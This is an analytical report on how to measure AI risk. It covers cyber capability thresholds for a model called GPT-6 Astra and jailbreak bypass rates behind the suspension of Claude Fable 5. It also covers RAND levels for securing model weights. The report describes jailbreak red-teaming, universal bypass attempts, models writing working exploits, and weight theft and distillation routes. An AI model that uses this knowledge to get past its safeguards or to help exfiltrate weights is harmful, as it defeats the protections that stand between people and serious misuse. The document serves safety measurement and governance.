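On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The strongest evidence came from trials in which company experts had Astra work on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or hints. Astra had source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents.

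Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. These results are better evidence than any benchmark score, because Astra carried out a version of what the threshold describes on real software.

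Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, some by using previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether two successes by OpenAI's own testers, plus Irregular's findings, amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement. A strict reader could say OpenAI had shown that Astra has the kind of ability the Critical threshold describes, but not that this ability extends to many systems. But since OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, Irregular's failed attacks don't establish that Astra is below the threshold, and treating it as Critical was the safer choice.

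Both announcements attribute the classification only to "we". OpenAI says its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for the 3 September release after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. It first opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

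### When a test saturates

By September OpenAI had retired two of the three tests behind the February decision, the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. CVE-Bench scores were already near the maximum in February, when GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

Scores flatten before they reach 100%. In the simplest statistical model that test designers use, the chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the test taker's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If all tasks are equally difficult, an AI model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73%. For a model three units above the difficulty, which scores 95%, one more unit adds only three points. A dashboard would show progress slowing even though ability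 was rising as fast as before.

A saturated test also cannot measure how far past the threshold a model is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, and a stronger model could not score higher.

The score also partly reflected Astra's recall of published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI suspected that the old flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws, all disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

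Replacing a test makes the old and new scores incomparable. OpenAI added four harder scenarios to the Cyber Range for GPT-5.3-Codex and reran older models on the larger set. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passes nine scenarios, all from the original 11, so its score is 82% on the old set and 60% on the new one. With a fixed limit of 80%, the same model would exceed the limit on the old set but not on the new one.

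Statisticians have the same difficulty when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by pricing both baskets for a while. OpenAI and Irregular did something similar when they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer tests next to Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, which asks models to break software of the kind OpenAI uses internally (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
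| SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber, which asks models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench, which asks models to carry out long attacks in several stages (10 challenges, each solved at least once) | 6 | 9 |

SRE-Bench was new to OpenAI's system cards and will be of little use for testing Astra's successor. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of CyScenarioBench in February, but seven months later the benchmark was nearly too easy for Astra. FrontierCyber is still far from too easy, so a score on it could serve as an alert level for the next model.

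The worst time for a test to saturate is just before a threshold decision, because the company must then find a new test, run it and decide what score counts as dangerous while a finished model awaits release. Choosing the score is the most delicate step, because a cutoff chosen after the model has been tested does not bind the company in advance.

OpenAI's biology tests for Critical show that choosing a pass mark is hard even when a company starts early. OpenAI began replacing the tests before it tested Astra. It calls setting a pass mark "difficult" for each of the three new tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the pass mark on all three and on a fourth test that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology, but that conclusion depends heavily on pass marks that have no track record.

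### Alert levels and longer series

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, which serve the same role as OpenAI's thresholds. The company also sets an alert threshold below each level to give earlier warning. In 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the critical level, and Google DeepMind brought forward its work on safeguards.

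OpenAI's three tests in February were a different kind of line. A model that passed them all immediately got the full High treatment, so the alert level and the limit were the same point. The December announcement worked as an alert, but only because somebody had noticed a trend and taken it seriously. For Critical, the August announcement came when staff were already working with Astra. A formal alert might have sounded one model earlier. If OpenAI had set one at 30 solved challenges on FrontierCyber, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have tripped it with 34. (That number is easy to pick in hindsight.)

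An alert of this kind works better with a long series of measurements behind it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, has published one that tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The institute first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend. The revision matters for planning because, over the six months between OpenAI's High and "cannot rule out" announcements, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second.

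The institute also publishes models' results in simulated attacks on whole networks. The two series would suit a board well because they come from outside the company and cover its competitors. A length in hours also has no maximum, although the institute can measure it only while it has long enough tasks. The series would not replace a company's own tests, because outsiders usually get a model late and for a short time. An average trend is also a poor guide to any one model, as the newest ones have shown.

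In a joint post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a more general way to set capability thresholds for the whole industry. It would combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

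Perplexity improves gradually and does not reach a perfect score, so it should saturate much later than a set of hacking exercises. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Missing the gains from reasoning is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where long chains of reasoning and action make a model dangerous. A board might learn from perplexity that a stronger model is coming, but it would still need the browser trial.

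### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Developers also watch for a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The indicator need not be a test, but OpenAI does use tests. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. This was below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI did not class Astra as High in self-improvement.

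Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index measures work that people actually hand over to the model, so a model can't raise the score just by being good at tests. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the result depends on what counts as leading.

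Anthropic's threshold is instead a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, which the company says it has not reached. That is compatible with Claude doing 26% of the work. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly, or more than half at a realistic speed. This calculation is rough, because the index does not measure hours saved, and Claude may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

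The index should therefore be a leading indicator, rising well before the threshold is reached. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, but it cannot double twice more because it is a share and would pass 100%. Anthropic would do well to set an alert level for it while it can still rise substantially.

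## Safeguard bypass rates: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A bypass rate measures how often people get prohibited help from a model despite its safeguards, whereas capability tests measure what the model can do. The difference especially matters for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights and which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards.

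Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88%) on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. The older Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8% of trials. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on this kind of work, because smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would be using something close to Mythos 5.

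### Eighteen days under export controls

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time the US had used these powers in this way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

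Anthropic confirmed that a report from Amazon had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Before Anthropic confirmed this, the cause was unclear. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that pointed to the Amazon report, but it also mentioned another possible cause. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute, had reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning one method that works across many kinds of prohibited request.

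News reports also disagree about how long the suspension lasted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (2026) gives two weeks, while The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) gives nearly three. The dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirm the longer figure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Two weeks fits only Mythos 5, which the government cleared for a set of US organisations on 26 June.

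### Does a narrow bypass justify a recall?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic argued that nobody can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the only evidence so far was verbal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

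Anthropic also argued that the bypass had exposed nothing special. It tested less capable models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Willison (2026) quoted a security expert who argued that this was not a bypass at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

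These comparisons are good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, although Anthropic ran them and had a lot to gain from the result. They are weaker evidence about the safeguards. The government could reasonably worry that researchers who found a small hole in the safeguards within three days would soon find a larger one that gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic responds that it set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may get past this "safety margin" without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

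Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Four measures and what they miss

A bypass rate is a control indicator in SaferAI's sense, but "the rate" can refer to several different quantities.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts on a fixed set of prohibited tasks | Depends on how much effort one attempt involves |
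| Expert hours to a universal bypass | Working time skilled testers need to find one method that works across many prohibited requests | Depends on the testers' skill and tools, and ignores narrow gaps |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful requests in real traffic that the classifiers let through | Nobody knows how many harmful requests there were |
| Time to fix | Time from the first report until the safeguards block the method for all users | A variation of the method may still work |

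Anthropic published results for the first two measures when it launched Fable 5. Because access to Fable 5 was limited, some testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards.

| Attacker | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty (rewards for anyone who finds a flaw) | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for a single task |
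| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier method, then about five on another | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks, but found no universal bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some longer attacks in part |

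The two successes in the public bounty were 0.002% of attempts, while the automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks, a rate 2,500 times as high. Both rates are correct, but an attempt in the bounty could be much shorter than one of the attacker's tasks. The bounty received about 100 attempts per hour, so many of them must have been brief, whereas the automated attacker could work on one task for hundreds of turns and start again after a block. A developer could therefore lower its reported bypass rate just by counting each message as an attempt.

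Comparisons of bypass rates are more informative when the attacker is the same. The same automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with default safeguards, so the 5% on Fable 5 is a real improvement.

### What a clean test record proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. At a true rate of p, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to support a limit of 0.1%.

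A rate of 1% is not very reassuring, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance. The second figure follows from the definition of the upper bound, which is the rate at which 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing a success. A test with no successes therefore never rules out that an attacker who tries as often as the testers did will probably get through.

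For the private bounty, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But the formula assumes independent attempts, and a small group of people with similar ideas will repeat one another's failures. Their 2,000 submissions may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. Successes can also repeat, because an attacker who has found a working method can use it again. A 1% rate could mean that one attempt in 100 works at random, or that one method in 100 works every time, and the second case is worse once somebody publishes the method.

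### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute mostly measures safeguards by how long experts take to bypass them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from December 2025, reports that the institute's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The institute described this as a roughly 40-fold increase (UKTN, 2025). The team had nonetheless broken every model it had tested.

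In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Safeguards may have improved since 2025 despite this result, because attackers improve too. Davies has observed that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve. To track progress over time, evaluators would therefore need to run old attacks on new models and new attacks on old models, much as developers rerun older models on a new capability test.

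Anthropic also used time as its measure, saying that Fable 5's safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as failure. The institute got the model to answer single hacking questions within hours, but after about two more days it still could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish. It was still working on the method when Fable 5 launched, and it warned that the time and effort it had spent were not a measure of how robust the model was compared with others. A board that saw only "over two days" on its dashboard would miss that warning.

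### Limits in company frameworks

SaferAI's graders found no company that had published a maximum bypass rate. xAI came closest. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) required an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" before release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) points out that xAI did not specify whether the queries include jailbreaks, and considers the plan ineffective even if they do. xAI (2026) has since issued a new framework, effective 30 June 2026, so the 1-in-20 limit may no longer apply.

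If the limit covers only plain requests, it measures ordinary refusals and gives the board little information about determined attackers. If it covers jailbreaks, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer in 20 independent attempts.

A model can also meet a limit on its average answer rate and still have a severe gap in its safeguards. In a test with 40 restricted queries on each of 25 topics, a model that refuses every query on 24 topics but answers all 40 on the last one, say nerve agents, would have an answer rate of 4% and pass. Real safeguards are uneven. Davies' team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

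Averages can even rank models in the wrong order for a particular harm. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 3.1% of test prompts across 16 policy areas, slightly more than the 2.5% for Opus 4.8. But on hacking tasks, where Anthropic had concentrated its effort, Fable 5's safeguards were far harder to bypass. Both models would have met a 5% limit on the average. A company should therefore set a separate limit for each severe harm and report the worst result alongside the average.

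A bypass-rate indicator also needs to account for the type of attack. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports results from 7,826 harmful requests put to the two models, with three judge models reviewing every apparent success. Both models stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that succeeded were ones that adapted to the model's responses. A low overall bypass rate could therefore simply mean that the test included many weak attacks.

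### Who decides what counts as a success

Two outside tests of Fable 5 gave different results. An unnamed partner of Anthropic tried 30 public jailbreaks with single hacking requests and got no harmful answers. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked on launch day. The tests used different jailbreaks and may have had different standards for a harmful answer. 0DIN had counted 130 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.7 and 91 against Opus 4.8, so its count fell by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim of a large improvement.

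Anthropic has rejected at least one public claim of a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. A usable bypass rate requires judges to settle such disputes by written criteria, preferably without knowing which model or company they are judging.

The miss rate in real traffic is even harder to measure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes many harmless requests and leaves out every harmful one that the classifiers missed. Staff could review a random sample of the sessions that got through, but even if 300 sessions contained nothing harmful, up to about 1% of the rest could still be harmful, or 10,000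 in a million. Planting known harmful requests gives a more precise rate, but only for the kinds of request the company has thought of. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks it did not foresee.

### A rule for the next bypass

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and it runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

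- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker learn the method?

The sum of the scores gives the initial level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops at 0. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak would probably have scored 0.

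So the result would have depended on a comparison Anthropic made after the order took effect. The comparison also changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same behaviour today scores 0 because every scanner detects that flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for a single finding, but it could lead to risk creep, since each new public model makes the next bypass look less serious.

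The draft grades jailbreaks but does not specify when a company or government should withdraw a model. A withdrawal rule would need numerical thresholds for breadth, repeatability and harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, an independent laboratory could have 72 hours to try a reported bypass 20 times on each of 20 prohibited tasks. The model would be withdrawn only if the bypass worked at least five times on each of at least ten tasks and its results exceeded what any of five named public models can produce. A bypass that met the harm threshold but not the others would lead to tighter classifiers. Any other bypass would get a routine fix within a week.

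Under this rule, the Amazon finding would have led to a routine fix if the laboratory had confirmed Anthropic's comparison. The UK institute's method might have come closer to triggering a withdrawal because it worked on questions in several areas of hacking, but nobody has published its success rate per task. Twenty attempts are too few to prove that a task is safe, because 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of 14%. But they are enough to detect a bypass that works a quarter of the time, since it would fail all 20 times only about once in 300 cases.

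The rule also needs a temporary measure for the 72 hours. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin and sent more hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which would have caused more false alarms. The new classifier did roughly this when Fable 5 returned, so a milder response than a worldwide shutdown was technically possible, though perhaps not within hours.

None of this works if reports don't reach the developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) found that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws. Anthropic now accepts reports about Fable 5's hacking safeguards without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for them. It has promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and to start work on the most severe cases as soon as it confirms their severity. It has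 set no deadline for confirming severity, so a board could not yet tell from the time taken to fix a jailbreak whether the company was late.

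## Security of model weights: the RAND security levels as indicators

The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 run on Anthropic's computers. A thief who copied the model's weights would have Mythos 5 without those classifiers, and Anthropic would have no logs of the thief's use and no account to close.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), provides the usual measure of protection against weight theft. It defines five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and assigned controls to match.

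| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, decoy files, two independent layers of security |
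| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, staged thefts, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues considered level 5 out of reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a standard for data centres at that level, has since appeared.

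### Why the level is a poor dashboard number

A board that tracked only the security level would see the same number for months, even as security improved or got worse. A company that has met nine tenths of the level 3 requirements is still at level 2. If an engineer at a level 3 company copies the weights to an unmonitored server, the company stays at level 3 on paper until the next assessment. Yet a thief needs only one badly protected copy, however good the rest of the security is.

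Deciding which real systems meet a given level also requires judgement, and Nevo and colleagues call it "challenging and even controversial". The experts they consulted largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed on levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

A RAND security level works better as a limit than as an indicator. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should stop, so a company can link it to a probability of theft, as in the hypothetical Cybench example. To learn whether the company still meets the limit in a given week, the board needs the underlying measures.

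| Measure | What changes it from week to week | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People and services able to read the weights | New staff, projects and tools | A shared service account counts once, however many people use it |
| Copies held | Researchers copy a model for an experiment | Nobody counts unregistered copies |
| Access grants past their review date | Reviewers fall behind | Reviewers can approve everything in one batch |
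| Data leaving weight storage | Ordinary transfers, or a theft | A patient thief stays below the daily alarm |
| Time to patch serious flaws | Vendors disclose new flaws | A good median can hide one neglected server |
| Red-team findings still open | Testers find flaws, engineers fix them | The number falls when testers stop testing |
| Time to detect a simulated theft | Each new exercise | Defenders may know that an exercise is coming |

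As with bypass rates, a board should see the worst reading as well as the average, because better patching does not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. A restricted interface eases this conflict by letting staff work with a model without being able to copy its weights. The dashboard should therefore count people who can copy the weights separately from people who can only use them.

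### How long a theft takes

Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of frontier models, whose weights take up terabytes. Suppose that a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and that the network lets at most 100 gigabytes a day out of weight storage. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A thief needs 20 days. But a thief can also store each weight with a quarter of the digits, which usually leaves a usable model, and then needs only five. If staff take two days to notice a simulated theft and another half day to cut it off, the company has a safety factor of two:

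safety factor = size of the smallest usable copy ÷ (daily outflow limit × days to notice and cut off) = 500 ÷ (100 × 2.5) = 2.

At a factor of one, the thief finishes copying the weights just as the defenders stop the transfer. The formula also assumes that defenders notice the theft. A thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day for 50 days may never stand out in the daily totals, so staff should also monitor the total over several months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some found them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to it.

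Measuring how reliably defenders detect theft takes many simulated thefts. If defenders catch all four of a year's quarterly exercises, their true detection rate could still be as low as 47%, because at that rate they would catch all four about 5% of the time. Catching 50 out of 50 would raise that lower bound to 94%. Running that many exercises requires automation, which RAND lists among the controls for level 4, and the result covers only the kinds of theft that testers have automated.

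### What developers claim

Anthropic has its own scale of safeguards, AI Safety Levels (ASL), and released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. In the full report, Anthropic conceded that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

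RAND's security level 3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes some of them. Anthropic's repeatedly revised safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3 security. In the month Anthropic activated the standard, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it made the standard easier to meet. A board should therefore see any change in an indicator's definition next to the reading.

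Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, now requires Anthropic to protect its models against insiders, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard even against companies' own chief executives, and its industry recommendations name RAND's level 4.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists similar controls, including encryption of the weights, approval by several people, detailed logs, rate limits on access, staff screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour. OpenAI gives no numbers and does not claim a RAND security level. Its outside audits and certificates (SOC 2 and ISO 27001) show that auditors have examined its controls, but not which attackers those controls would stop.

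The closest thing to an independent rating of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is a second-hand news report. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report concerns resilience to attack and does not claim that anyone has stolen weights, as the Greek site newmoney points out in *Financial Times: Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic*. The report also relays the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, that their protection falls well short of what is needed against sophisticated state attacks.

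If the rating is right, Anthropic is at least one level below what it recommends for the industry. But "at or just below" does not show whether an organised criminal gang or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights. The measures underlying the level would help to answer that.

### Three incidents that left the weights in place

In the publicly reported incidents of 2025 and 2026 most relevant to model access, outsiders or insiders got something valuable without copying the weights.

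In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted predecessor of Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports, citing Bloomberg, that one member worked for a contractor with legitimate access to Anthropic's services. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming conventions, which it had learned from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's environment.

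The group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos used the model but is not known to have copied it, so the number of copies and the outflow from weight storage would not have changed. The contractor's access was authorised, so it would have counted as a normal grant. The group reportedly avoided hacking requests and had the model build simple websites, so misuse monitoring had little to detect. A count of unapproved people using restricted models would have included the group, but only if Anthropic checked who was using its suppliers' accounts. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group had already used other unreleased Anthropic models, so that count might have risen earlier. Companies could also track how long it takes, after a supplier is breached, to replace every address and password the breach exposed.

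In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. There is no verdict yet. Even if the charge is true, none of the seven measures would have changed, because they cover files and the device would have recorded conversations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To cover know-how, the company would have to count the people who can read research code and documents. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, according to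 people familiar with its practices.

The largest reported campaigns to copy frontier models' abilities used ordinary access to the models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that six China-based AI firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. The method is distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. The copy is imperfect, but making it doesn't require the weights.

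Distillation through paid accounts would look like sales growth on a dashboard. RAND lists it among 38 ways to steal weights. RAND's security level 3 includes a cap on requests from the same login, but a copier can evade it by spreading requests over many accounts. A better indicator is the number of answers sent to groups of accounts linked by payment details, network address or similar patterns of questions. This indicator will raise false alarms, since a large business customer can look much the same.

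### An escalation rule for rising capability

In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, capability thresholds determined when protection had to increase, and required safeguards determined by how much. Anthropic then activated ASL-3 before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed it, having anticipated the possibility when it launched the previous model. Raising protection before settling that question is the right order for security, because someone can steal a dangerous model's weights as soon as they exist.

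A company needs to start building security long before its models require it. Nevo and colleagues warn that some of the strictest measures may take years. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months. At that pace, if the security for Critical takes 18 months to build, a company that starts when its first model reaches High will finish 11 months late.

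The rule below uses OpenAI's two tiers. All its numbers are invented.

| Measure | Must hold at High | Must hold at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| People and services able to copy the weights | At most 50 | At most 15 |
| Copies held | At most 10 | At most 4 |
| Access grants past their review date | None by more than a week | None |
| Oldest serious unpatched flaw on a machine that can reach the weights | 14 days | 3 days |
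| Serious red-team findings still open | None older than 30 days | None |
| Safety factor against theft over the network | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Simulated thefts caught, of the last 50 | At least 45 | All 50 |

1. Two weeks before each round of capability tests, the head of security takes all seven readings and a second team checks them.
2. If the tests show that the model has reached a tier, or staff cannot rule it out, the limits for that tier apply the same day.
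3. If a reading misses its limit, staff stop making copies and granting access within four hours. They tell the chief executive and the board's safety committee that day, and they have seven days to fix the problem.
4. If the reading still misses its limit after seven days, the company halts training and internal use, deletes all but two copies of the weights and locks those in storage without a network connection. Work resumes only when the committee has seen evidence that every limit holds.

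The fourth step goes beyond a pause because stopping training does nothing to protect weights that already exist.

Suppose the model in the earlier example reaches Critical. Its safety factor of 2 is too low, but engineers can halve the outflow limit to 50 gigabytes a day, which raises the factor to 500 ÷ (50 × 2.5) = 4. The change takes an afternoon, though researchers who move large files will complain. If 40 people can also copy the weights, 25 of them must lose that ability, and most of those 25 will need a restricted interface to keep working. A good interface takes more than seven days to build, so a company without one ends up at step 4. The readings taken two weeks before the tests give some warning, but a company will pass only if it began preparing for Critical long before then.

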